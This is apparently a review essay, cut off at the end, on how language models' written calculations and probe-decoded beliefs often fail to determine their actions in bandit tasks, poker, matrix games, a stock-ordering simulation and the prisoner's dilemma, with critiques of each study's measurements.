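A multi-armed bandit is a set of slot machines, or here coloured buttons, that pay out at unknown average rates. The model presses one button at a time, 50 times in all, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. Each button's average payout lies between 0 and 1, and individual payouts vary randomly around it. Pressing the button that has paid best so far earns reward now, while trying another might reveal a better one.

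The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule handles this trade-off by giving each button a score and pressing the one with the highest:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of presses of this button. Suppose after 20 presses, button A has averaged 0.6 over 16 presses and button B has averaged 0.4 over 4. A scores 0.6 + 0.61 = 1.21 and B scores 0.4 + 1.22 = 1.62. A player following the rule presses B next, because four presses are little evidence of how good it is. A button with no presses has an infinite score, so the player would try it before A or B.

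Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, a Google model from 2024, to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. They counted a calculation as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, even if the numbers were somewhat off. They called a press optimal if the chosen button actually had the highest score, and greedy if it was the best button tried so far but not the best overall.

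About 89% of the model's calculations were correct. (The paper also gives 87%, and the entries in its results table add up to 90%.) After a correct calculation, the model made the optimal press only 24% of the time. It made the greedy press 64% of the time and some other press 12% (table in the conference version, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026).

### What the model knew and where it went wrong

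For every greedy press in this count, the model passed over a button it had never tried. Once it has tried every button, pressing the best one counts as optimal rather than greedy. Most of the measured gap therefore comes from the model not trying new buttons. The "knowing" is also easier than it sounds, because in these cases the model only had to give an untried button an infinite score.

Schmied and colleagues print a response that shows how this can happen. The history contains four presses of blue and seven of green. Gemma calculates scores of 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green (the correct figures are 1.59 and 1.62). It gives every other button an infinite score and adds that it will explore those later. It then writes, "The button with the highest UCB value is green", and presses green.

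The model drew a conclusion that contradicted its own numbers, then made the press that matched that conclusion. The term "knowing-doing gap" doesn't fit this case well, because it suggests a model that decides correctly and then fails to carry out its decision. A single example cannot show how many of the other responses went the same way. The researchers also tried stronger wording, telling the model that infinite scores always beat finite ones, but the results remained similar.

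### What reinforcement learning changed

The researchers then trained the smaller 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 with reinforcement learning. The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing a button and were rewarded according to the payout. With ten buttons, the 2B model tried about 40% of them before training, and the larger models tried about 65%. Training raised the share of buttons the 2B model tried by about 12 percentage points. It also reduced regret, the reward lost compared with always pressing the best button, although in one comparison the 9B model did better without training. A bonus for pressing untried buttons increased exploration more, raising the share tried from 50% to 70%.

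Training also reduced the 2B model's tendency to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its history, even if that button gave low rewards. When the history contained up to ten repetitions, the model did this 70% of the time before training and 35% afterwards.

According to the paper's abstract, reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers measured the gap in the untrained 27B model but trained the 2B and 9B versions, which had struggled to calculate the scores. Training made these smaller models explore more, which could happen without their acting more reliably on their own calculations.

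Another experiment shows that models can explore well without writing out a calculation. The researchers trained models to imitate records of UCB play, which either included the calculations or listed only the buttons pressed. Both kinds of training brought regret close to that of UCB. The UCB algorithm had already worked out which buttons to press, just as an engine works out the moves for chess networks that imitate it.

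### Two places for a poker decision to go wrong

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, separates two failures that the bandit study combines: failing to draw the conclusion that follows from the reasoning, and failing to act on that conclusion. The setting is Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which each player combines two private cards with up to five shared ones. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise it.

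Two quantities matter here. Equity is the share of the pot that a hand would win on average if everyone stayed in until the end. Pot odds compare the price of calling with what there is to win:

pot odds = cost of calling / (pot + cost of calling)

If the pot holds 50 chips and calling costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. A hand with equity of 0.42 would win 0.42 × 60 = 25.2 chips on average, which is more than the 10 chips it costs to call, so calling beats folding. Calling and folding have the same expected value when equity equals the pot odds.

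To check whether models carry out their conclusions, Wang compared the decision stated in the text with the action submitted to the game. One method of finding the stated decision was a simple parser that searched the text for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last one. The other was to have the model write its decision on a separate line after the word DECISION.

| Model | Mismatch, conclusion guessed from free text | Mismatch, conclusion read from the tag |
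|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | too few readable answers | 1.4% |

The parser makes mistakes because models discuss moves they don't intend to make. If a model writes "I should raise here, though against a tighter opponent it would be best to call", the parser records a call. It also found no conclusion in 49% of Haiku's answers and 24% of Flash-Lite's. The sample sizes implied by Wang's margins of error suggest that the two Haiku figures come from different prompts. But the Flash-Lite figures appear to come from a single set of decisions, and they show a similar drop.

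Reading the tag corrects a measurement error, but it also makes the test easy, because the model writes "DECISION: call" and then submits a call almost immediately. Agreement between the two shows that the model can copy its own last word but, like the consistency scores in chess, doesn't show that the preceding reasoning influenced the choice.

### A rule that says raise and a decision to call

To study the step from reasoning to conclusion, Wang had models fill in labelled lines for their estimate of equity, the pot odds, the rule and the decision. In one logged hand, Haiku gives its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167. It then writes out the rule, which is to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if equity exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. Its equity exceeds the pot odds by 0.253, so it should raise under this rule. Instead it calls, writing that the hand's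 "marginal strength against multiple opponents" does not justify raising.

Wang computed the reference action by applying nearly the same rule to an equity estimated from 500 random simulations. Haiku's action matched the reference in 62.1% of 1,928 decisions. Wang ran the same test on DeepSeek-Reasoner, which is trained to reason at length before answering. The table shows the causes of the disagreements that Wang could classify.

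| Cause of the disagreement | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Equity estimate wrong by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Decision contradicts the model's own numbers and the rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline case | 28.8% | 40.1% |

Misapplied rules therefore account for 11.3% of Haiku's decisions and 3.1% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's larger problem was estimating equity. When its estimates were far off, they were usually too low. DeepSeek's figures cover only the 62% of its answers that included all the labelled lines, but Wang considers the difference between the models too large for the missing answers to explain.

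When Haiku misapplied the rule, it erred on the side of caution 99.5% of the time, calling, checking (passing without a bet) or folding when the rule required a raise. Wang argues that a model that could not compare two numbers would err in both directions. Haiku's stated equity in these cases was also well above the threshold for raising, by 0.19 on average.

This argument depends on how often the rule prescribes a raise. When no one has bet, calling costs nothing, so the pot odds are zero and the rule prescribes a raise with any equity above 0.05, which covers almost every hand. A player can only deviate from an instruction to raise by being more passive. If most of the instructions were to raise, even random errors would look overwhelmingly cautious.

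Wang's prompt also supplied the rule word for word, and Haiku copied it out. It is crude poker advice because it ignores position, the number of opponents and what a raise would reveal. Haiku may have called because it judged the rule wrong for that hand. It would then have disobeyed an instruction without acting against its own view of the best move. Wang rightly points out that the decision contradicts the rule whether or not the rule is good, but contradicting a supplied rule is weaker evidence of a knowing-doing gap than contradicting a belief the model formed itself.

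### Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically

Wang attributes the errors to cautious language overriding the calculation. To test this, Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, add no qualitative remarks about the hand, and raise whenever the numbers required it. In a new run with the original and revised prompts at the same table, the revised prompt reduced the share of decisions that misapplied the rule from 13.9% to 6.8%. Agreement with the reference action rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Of the remaining misapplications, 96.4% were still cautious.

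The instruction clearly affects what the model does, but it both forbade the cautious remarks and told the model more firmly to raise. The firmer wording alone might have been enough to change the model's play. In the logged hand, the remark about marginal strength comes after the decision line, so it cannot have caused the decision, although an unwritten judgement of the same kind might have.

Wang also finds that including a rule in the prompt, without asking for any working, does not reliably improve agreement with the reference. Haiku agreed 54.6% of the time under this prompt and 61.0% when told to think step by step. But the rule in this prompt allowed either a call or a raise whenever equity exceeded the pot odds, while the reference required a raise once the difference reached 0.05, so a model could follow the rule and still be marked wrong.

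### A judge, a solver and a more consistent player

Models sometimes fail to act on their own conclusions. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a hand in which Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, holds a three and a ten. It correctly reasons that the hand is weak and that folding is best, but then raises.

To find out how common such mismatches are, the researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to score how well the action fitted the reasoning, from 0 to 2, in 20 traces from each of five models. Average scores ranged from 1.53 for Qwen2.5-3B to 1.88 for o4-mini. One complete mismatch in 20 traces lowers the average by 0.1, so a score of 1.85 could mean one or two bad traces or several slightly doubtful ones. The researchers also tested GPT-4.1-mini on 20 professional-style traces, and it gave them all full marks. This shows that it recognises good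 reasoning, but not how reliably it detects a mismatch.

For the smaller models, factual accuracy was a much bigger problem than consistency. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.18 out of 2 for factual accuracy in Leduc Hold'em, a simplified six-card poker game. Even GPT-4o, a much larger model, rated a king and a ten as weak and favored folding, although the hand had about 60% equity.

Dai and colleagues tried to correct these faults by training Qwen2.5-7B. They first had it imitate 5,000 examples that combined a solver's actions with reasoning written by GPT-5-mini, then used reinforcement learning with rewards based on the solver's evaluation of each action. The solver uses counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that plays a game against itself many times and shifts towards the actions that would have done better. In two-player poker, its average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither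 player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

In Leduc Hold'em, this training raised the consistency score from 1.68 to 1.86, about the same as o4-mini's. Factual accuracy improved only from 0.86 to 1.06. The model still lost 34 chips to the solver over 100 games, compared with 68.5 before training. In one trace, it described an action as optimal although the prompt did not list it as a legal move. Mistaken knowledge like this limits the benefit of closing the gap between reasoning and action, since a model that consistently follows mistaken reasoning plays poorly.

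The more successful system, ToolPoker, lets the model call a solver. Each call returns a recommended action along with the equity and other figures, which the model uses in its explanation before acting. ToolPoker lost only 3 chips to the solver in Leduc Hold'em and 5 to a neural version of it in limit Texas Hold'em. Its consistency score in limit Texas Hold'em was 1.94, or 1.90 with GPT-5 as the judge.

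The agreement between reasoning and action is unsurprising, since both come from the solver's answer and training rewarded the model for matching the solver's action. When the solver, the model's source of accurate numbers, was only intermittently available, factual accuracy fell first, while the reasoning stayed relatively consistent with the actions.

### How much of the disagreement is measurement

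The studies report very different gaps partly because they compare different things.

| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schmied and colleagues | A correct calculation and the button pressed | Mismatch in 76% of cases |
| Wang, free text | A conclusion guessed by a parser and the action | Mismatch in 22–26% of cases |
| Wang, decision tag | A labelled conclusion and the action | Mismatch in 0.7–1.8% of cases |
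| Wang, labelled reasoning | The stated numbers and rule, and the conclusion | Contradiction in 11.3% (Haiku) and 3.1% (DeepSeek) of decisions |
| Dai and colleagues | The whole trace and the action, as scored by a judge | 1.53–1.88 out of 2 |

Parser error explains nearly all of the difference between Wang's two figures for carrying out a conclusion. It does not explain the bandit result, because Schmied and colleagues extracted the scores from marked sections of the text and did not have to infer a conclusion from prose. Their 76% includes any failure between calculating the scores and pressing a button. If most responses resembled the one they print, Wang's method would count them as failures to draw the right conclusion and would record almost no failures to act on the conclusion drawn. Dai and colleagues' score also covers both drawing a conclusion and acting on it, since they told the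 judge to check whether the reasoning implied the action.

Wang's 11.3% may be too low because it includes only contradictions in decisions that also disagreed with the reference. It excludes cases where the model misjudged its equity, broke the rule and happened to choose the reference action. The tasks and models also differ between studies, so Gemma 2's reluctance to press new buttons may not have the same cause as Haiku's reluctance to raise. All the models in these studies are well behind the strongest current ones.

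The evidence best fits the view that models usually carry out the decision they state, but often state one that does not follow from their own figures. None of these studies edited the reasoning to see whether the action would change. Nor did any look inside the network, where researchers have found a separate gap between the beliefs they can decode and the model's actions. Wang's labelled lines would make such an edit easy. A researcher could change Haiku's stated equity from 0.42 to 0.10 and have the model continue from there. If it still called, the number was probably not guiding its decision.

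### Why following the odds is not yet planning

A model could follow the pot-odds rule perfectly without planning. Equity averages over the cards still to come, but it leaves out everything the players might do next, as the myopic rule did in four-in-a-row.

Suppose a pot holds 60 chips, calling costs 20, and one card is still to come. The player has a 20% chance of completing a winning hand and will fold otherwise. The pot odds are 20/80, or 25%, which is more than the chance of winning, so the player should fold under the pot-odds rule. If there is no more betting, folding is right, because calling is worth 0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 20 = −4 chips on average. But if the opponent would pay another 40 chips when the winning card arrives, calling is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 20 = +4 chips.

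An experimenter could test whether a model looks ahead by changing only how many chips the opponent has left. A player who looks ahead will call when the opponent has chips left and fold when the opponent has none, because an opponent without chips cannot add to the pot. A player following the rule will fold in both cases. Wang's prompts already list every player's chips, so the test would require little new work.

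The UCB rule has the same limitation. Trying an unknown button is valuable because the player can use what it learns on later presses, yet the formula has no term for how many presses remain. On the last press, a planner would choose a button known to average 0.8 over an untried one expected to average 0.5, but UCB would still choose the untried one. The rule's designers thought about the future, but an agent that applies the rule is following a reactive policy.

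Departing from the rule can be sensible. With 20 buttons and only 50 presses, the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2 lost less reward than UCB, because UCB spends its first 20 presses trying each button once. But the models do not appear to have taken the short horizon into account. When Schmied and colleagues doubled the number of presses to 100 in the ten-button task, the 2B and 27B models still stopped trying new buttons early. A planner would have explored more, because it would have had more presses in which to use any better button it found.

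## Hidden-information games: beliefs that do not reach the action

The poker and bandit studies compared a model's actions with numbers it had written down. A model that answers immediately writes no such numbers, but researchers can still look for an estimate in its activations or ask the model for one separately.

To act well when part of a game is hidden, a player has to infer the hidden state from what she has seen, then choose the best action given that inference. A bad move does not show which step failed. Someone who calls a bet and loses may have misjudged the opponent's cards, or may have judged them correctly and called anyway. A good move does not prove that both steps succeeded, because two errors can cancel out.

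### One comparison of payoffs

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tried to measure the two steps separately. In their simplest game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B at the same time, round after round. The opponent chooses at random with fixed probabilities. The model does not know these probabilities but can estimate them from the record of earlier rounds. One of the prompts includes these payoffs for the model:

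| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| Model plays B | 8.5 | 4.2 |

If the opponent plays A with probability p, the expected payoffs are

A: 3.7p + 9.1(1 − p) = 9.1 − 5.4p

B: 8.5p + 4.2(1 − p) = 4.2 + 4.3p

A and B are worth the same when p is about 0.505. Against an opponent who plays A 30% of the time, A is worth 7.48 and B is worth 5.49, so the model should play A. If it plays B, it may have estimated 30% and failed at the second step, or estimated 70% and chosen correctly given a wrong belief.

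In some of the games, the model can choose the better action without any belief about the opponent. In the study's main example prompt, A gives 4.2 or 4.4 and B gives 9.6 or 7.9, so B is better whatever the opponent does. With payoffs drawn independently at random, one action is better against both of the opponent's moves in half of all games. A model that chooses the worse action in such a game has failed to compare the payoffs, regardless of what it believes about the opponent.

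### Decoded and stated beliefs

Sobotka and colleagues also used two games in which players have more to infer. Their version of Kuhn poker has three players, a deck of 20 numbered cards and up to three rounds of betting, and the hidden state is the other players' cards. In The Chameleon, four players see a list of 16 words, and everyone except one player, the chameleon, knows which word is secret. Each player gives a one-word clue, then they vote on who the chameleon is. The hidden state is the secret word for the chameleon and the chameleon's identity for the other players.

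The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b. They trained linear probes to predict the game's hidden state from the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose. They also asked each model to state the hidden state in words. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder readout.

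This comparison favours the probes somewhat, because a probe for the opponent's strategy was trained on about 2,600 games with the right answers attached, whereas the model had to answer without practice. But training alone does not explain the probes' accuracy. An equally simple predictor trained on the raw record of the game did no better than chance at identifying the opponent's type or the equilibrium strategies, both of which the probes could partly identify. It did almost as well as the probe only at estimating how often the opponent plays A, which requires little more than counting.

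The first step often fails too. In one version of the matrix game, the opponent is one of two types, and the prompt gives each type's strategy. With the larger models, the probes identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time. When each type had different strategies for red and blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65%.

Beliefs also became less responsive as games went on. If type 1 plays A 28% of the time and type 2 plays it 63% of the time, then by Bayes' rule, seeing an A should multiply the odds of type 1 by 0.28/0.63, or 0.44. Early in a game, Llama's decoded beliefs moved by about the right amount, but later they moved too little. By round 10, the correlation between the actual and correct changes in belief had fallen to less than half its initial value.

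### What acting on the belief would earn

To measure the second step, Sobotka and colleagues calculated what a player would earn in the matrix games by always choosing the best reply to the decoded belief. That strategy would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games.

The 95% figure counts any gain over the model's own probabilities, however small. In the worked example, a model that plays A 90% of the time against the 30% opponent earns 7.28 on average, while always playing A earns 7.48. This game counts as one in which acting on the belief would have earned more, even though the model nearly always makes the right choice. So the figure mainly reflects how often the decoded belief pointed to the better action.

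The size of the loss is better evidence of a gap between beliefs and actions. Llama's play covered only 34.4% of the distance from random choice to optimal play. Best replies to its decoded beliefs would have covered 96.2% of the remaining distance. The models also fell short when the researchers scored only their most likely action, so the result does not depend on the small probabilities they gave to other actions.

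Part of the loss comes from Llama's preference for the letter A. When A was the best reply to the decoded belief, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9. When B was best, the probability it gave B was much lower and varied widely. Llama still preferred A when the researchers listed B first. This very simple reactive habit lowers Llama's payoff however good its beliefs are.

To test whether the decoded beliefs influence the choice, the researchers used the probe's direction to steer the activations towards a different opponent. In about 70% of trials in the matrix games, where chance is 50%, the model's choice moved towards what it does when it really faces such an opponent. For gpt-oss-20b in poker, the result was close to chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices much more than steering did and reduced the preference for A, but it did not consistently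 raise their payoffs.

### Does a probe read the model's beliefs?

The rhyme experiments showed that a probe can read information that has almost no effect on the output. If the same is true in these games, calling the decoded estimates the model's beliefs is misleading, and the weak effect of steering shows only that the researchers changed something the model does not use to choose its moves.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found this kind of mismatch outside games. They studied a probe that uses the activations of Gemma 2 9B to predict whether a factual statement is true. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing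 the same number of features that ranked highly only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

Sobotka and colleagues anticipate the objection and give two replies. First, they define a belief as the most accurate estimate that a linear readout can extract at the moment of choice. The parts of a transformer that process activations begin by applying a linear map to them, so the next computation can use whatever a linear probe can read. If the network fails to use it, they call that failure a belief-action gap. Second, the payoff comparison holds whether or not the model uses the probe's direction, because the comparison changes nothing inside the network.

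I find the second reply convincing, but it shows only that the model earned less than the information in its activations allowed, which is a weaker claim than the word "belief" suggests. Counting moves in the prompt gives almost the same estimate of the opponent's strategy as the probe does, so a similar comparison can be made without a probe. The first reply shows only that a later component could have learned to read the information. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that only a small, privileged part of what a model represents is available for report and flexible use, which would leave a lot of decodable information outside that part.

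Models can also choose well when the belief is hard to decode. In another experiment, the two types of opponent differed only in their payoffs, so identifying the type meant working out how each would play. The probes were least accurate here, yet Llama chose the best reply 94% of the time, more often than when the prompt stated the opponent's possible strategies. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that Llama may have worked directly from the payoffs and the record of past moves, without representing the type.

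Researchers can avoid the dispute over probes by asking the model for its belief. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) tested three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters on five small hidden-information games. After each action, the researchers used a separate prompt to elicit the model's belief about the opponent's hidden state, then checked whether the action was a best reply to that belief. In games where the model's actions varied with the state, Qwen2.5-14B's actions were best replies 19 percentage points more often than chance, Mistral-Nemo's 17 points more often, and OLMo-2-13B's 4 points less often. But the belief prompt described an opponent with no exploitable weaknesses and the action prompt did not, so the difference in wording may explain some of the mismatch between beliefs and actions.

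### Letting the model reason first

In their main prompt, Sobotka and colleagues tell the model to reply with only the letter of its action, so their main results describe choices made without written reasoning. In an appendix, they repeat the tests on newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing first, but leave out the tests that need activations. The newer models' stated beliefs were more accurate in almost every test, their updating deteriorated more slowly, and the preference for certain letters mostly disappeared.

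The appendix gives payoff results only for GPT-5.4 mini, which did not reason in writing. Acting on its own stated beliefs would have raised its payoff in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three. The gap between this model's beliefs and its actions was therefore already small in the two-action games, and nobody has measured it this way for the reasoning models.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (October 2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues measured a similar gap before and after written reasoning. In their task, gpt-oss-20b moves through a small grid, picks up a key, opens a door and reaches a goal. The prompt shows the entire grid, so nothing is hidden. Here, the model's beliefs are what probes can decode about its position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open.

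The researchers also needed to know what the model values. They inferred a value g for each state from its choices, by finding the values that made those choices most probable if it compares only the states one move away. The gap is then

R = maxₐ′ E[g(state after a′)] − E[g(state after the action taken)],

where E averages over the states the model might be in, according to the decoded belief. Suppose the belief gives 70% to state 1 and 30% to state 2. Moving left is worth 4 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and moving right is worth 1 and 2. Left is worth 2.8 on average and right is worth 1.3, so a model that moves right has a gap of 1.5.

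| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |
| Gain from knowing the true state | 0.214 | 0.314 |

After reasoning, actions matched the decoded beliefs more closely, even though those beliefs had become less precise. On states not seen in training, the probes identified the exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

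The improvement may be partly an artefact. A vague belief averages over many states, which tends to bring the values of the four moves closer together and so shrinks the gap. Moves will also look more consistent with values that predict them better, and the researchers fitted the values separately for the two conditions. The fitted values predicted 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after.

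Their experiments on the text are more informative about what reasoning does. They interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. Its preferred move changed six times on average, then typically settled about halfway through the trace. Only 14 of the 682 changes coincided with a change in whether the model correctly reported some fact about its current situation. In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

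Adding a sentence that declared the model's second-favourite move correct often changed its choice. This always worked when the model gave a probability below 0.7 to the move it was going to make, and it still worked 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the choice 9.6% of the time. Steering the activations near the end of the reasoning produced the intended move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than pushing them in a random direction. The text clearly influences the action, but a verdict can change the move without any forecast to support it. The same may be true of the verdicts that survived the four-in-a-row deletions.

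### Pricing the gap against a Bayesian player

The model sees everything in the grid, and the matrix games need only one comparison. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) uses a business simulation that is closer to the decisions people might delegate. The model orders stock for an importer for 26 weeks while six hidden conditions change: demand, supplier reliability, freight rates, port congestion, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. Each week it sees noisy signs of these conditions, such as how long ships wait for a berth, and must explain its order in writing.

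Shipping a unit by sea costs about $4 and takes at least three weeks, while shipping it by air costs $15 and takes until the next week. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20, and each unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week. A model that recognises trouble early can therefore avoid shortages cheaply.

Deb and Krishnan compare each model with two reference players. The first follows a simple rule, topping up stock and orders in transit to about 93 units each week and ignoring every sign of trouble. The second receives the same observations as the model and updates a probability for each hidden condition by Bayes' rule. It then samples about 200 possible futures, tries a short list of actions in each and takes the cheapest. The score is

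skill = (simple rule's cost − model's cost) / (simple rule's cost − Bayesian player's cost).

In one scenario, following the simple rule cost $9,101, the Bayesian player spent $6,932 on average and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Compared with the rule, Claude saved $562 and the Bayesian player saved $2,169, so Claude's skill score was 562/2,169, or 0.26. A score of 0 means that it did no better than the rule, and 1 means that it matched the Bayesian player.

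| Model | Periods of trouble it named | Average skill | Weeks with trouble it had named that still ended in a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% |

All four models detected nearly the same amount of trouble, usually within a week, but their costs differed widely. Two did worse on average than a rule that detects nothing. Shortages alone do not explain the difference, since Claude had the most shortages after a correct diagnosis but the second-best skill. DeepSeek seems to have lost money by overreacting. When the canal closed for two weeks, DeepSeek locked in its freight rate for four weeks, bought air freight and ordered 80 more units, although 117 were already on the way and demand was about 20 a week.

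All four models also had shortages more often in weeks when they had named the trouble than in weeks when they had missed it. Deb and Krishnan attribute this to severe trouble being easier to notice and harder to withstand, so they do not rank models by this rate.

They conclude that the models fail mostly in acting rather than perceiving. But the Bayesian player does much more than name a problem, since its belief includes how likely the problem is and how long it may last. It also knows the true probabilities of each condition starting and ending, while the models get only a description in words. Some of the lost skill may therefore come from models naming a problem correctly but poorly estimating how it will develop.

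### The forecast between belief and action

STOCKTAKE requires a third step that the matrix games do not. A manager who knows that the port is congested still has to predict what stock will be available in three weeks under each possible order. A model can fail at this prediction even if all its beliefs about the present are correct.

One of Claude's runs shows how hard it is to locate such a failure. Claude diagnosed port congestion in week 16 and skipped that week's sea order. By week 22 it had no stock, but it declined to order because 104 units were already in transit. Deb and Krishnan criticise it for counting units stuck behind the congestion as usable stock. But a sea order placed in week 22 would have arrived in week 25 at the earliest, when the port cleared and the delayed units landed anyway. Only air freight could have relieved the shortage sooner, so the mistakes that led to it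 probably came in earlier weeks, when Claude failed to predict it.

Looking ahead would gain nothing in the matrix games. The opponent's probabilities are fixed, so the model's choice has no effect on later rounds, and the best reply in each round is also the best long-term policy. A model could play perfectly by counting the opponent's moves and making one comparison, much like the myopic player in four-in-a-row. Even if a model consistently acted on its beliefs, that would therefore not prove that it looks ahead. Actions can also match stated beliefs when the model mostly ignores the state of the game. Kingston and colleagues give this explanation for one model whose actions and stated beliefs agreed 65% of the time in Goofspiel, a card game with simultaneous bids.

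If the belief that researchers measured does not guide the model's action, the model is not planning by working out the consequences of each action under that belief and taking the best. It could still be planning from some other representation, as Llama's good choices against opponents whose type could not be decoded suggest.

The test suggested for poker, which changes only the future, would also work for STOCKTAKE. Researchers could tell the model that the congested port will clear in one week, or in six, and have it forecast its stock for each week before ordering. If the forecast changed correctly but the order did not, the model would have looked ahead without using the forecast. If neither changed, it would probably be reacting to the word "congestion".

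## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: foresight or a fixed response

Unlike the matrix games that Sobotka and colleagues used, the repeated prisoner's dilemma can reward looking ahead, because a move may affect how the opponent plays later. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Most of the studies below use these payoffs:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
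|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, defecting scores more whatever the opponent does, yet two players who both defect get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. If the players will meet again, the opponent may retaliate against a defection, so even a selfish player can have a reason to cooperate.

### Strategies that remember one round

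A player can also cooperate without considering the future. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines a strategy as a rule that turns the history of both players' moves into a probability of cooperating. A memory-one strategy uses only the last round, so four probabilities describe everything it does after the opening move. In the table, CD means that the player cooperated and the opponent defected, and DC means the reverse.

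| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All five strategies are reactive policies, and all except always defect start by cooperating. Tit-for-tat copies the opponent's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until someone defects, then defects for the rest of the game. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its move after earning 3 or 5 points and switches after earning 0 or 1.

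Always cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift all cooperate every round against an opponent who does the same. So does a player who looks ahead and expects that a defection would gain 2 points now but lose more later through retaliation. Watching more rounds doesn't help distinguish these players, because the situations in which they would act differently never arise. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger, for example, differ only after a round in which the player defected and the opponent cooperated (DC), and neither strategy ever defects first.

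Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*. They trained a classifier to recognise strategies from moves, using artificial records of the four strategies in the table other than grim trigger. It identified about 94% of the records correctly when 5% of the moves were random. But the ten-round games that language models played often fitted several strategies at once, so the researchers added rules that give a record every label it fits. The classifier has no label for a player who looks ahead, and adding one would not help, because that player's moves could match any of the other labels.

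### A test that changes only the future

To separate foresight from a fixed response, an experimenter can vary the chance of another round. Call this chance δ, and suppose the opponent plays grim trigger. A player who always cooperates earns, on average,

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A player who defects now earns 5 points, then 1 point in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

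Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. When δ is 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 points and defection 14. When δ is 0.25, cooperation is worth 4 points and defection 5.33.

A planner playing for points should therefore switch from cooperating to defecting when δ falls below 1/2, and should ignore changes in δ that do not cross that threshold. A memory-one strategy consists of four numbers that do not depend on δ, so it will not change at all.

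The threshold depends on the opponent. Tit-for-tat resumes cooperating after the player does, so a player can alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns 5/(1 − δ²). Steady cooperation earns at least as much only if δ is at least 2/3. Uncertainty also raises the threshold. If the player thinks the opponent plays grim trigger with probability q and otherwise always cooperates, cooperation is worthwhile only when δ is at least 1/(2q), because an unconditional cooperator never punishes defection. Against an opponent who always defects, defecting is best at any δ. Never cooperating is therefore not enough to show that a model has failed the test, since its choices may be based on the assumption that the opponent will always defect.

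### Gemini adapted and GPT-4o-mini did not

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. In six of them, the players were ten classic strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model, with two copies of each, and all played one another. After each of five phases, strategies that had scored well gained copies and weak ones lost them. Before every move, the language models received the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that the match would end after that round. They wrote a short rationale, then chose a move.

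The main comparison is between GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now several generations old. The chance of the game ending after each round was 10%, 25% or 75%, so δ was 0.90, 0.75 or 0.25. Only 0.25 is below the threshold for grim trigger or tit-for-tat. The four right-hand columns give the probability of cooperating after each outcome.

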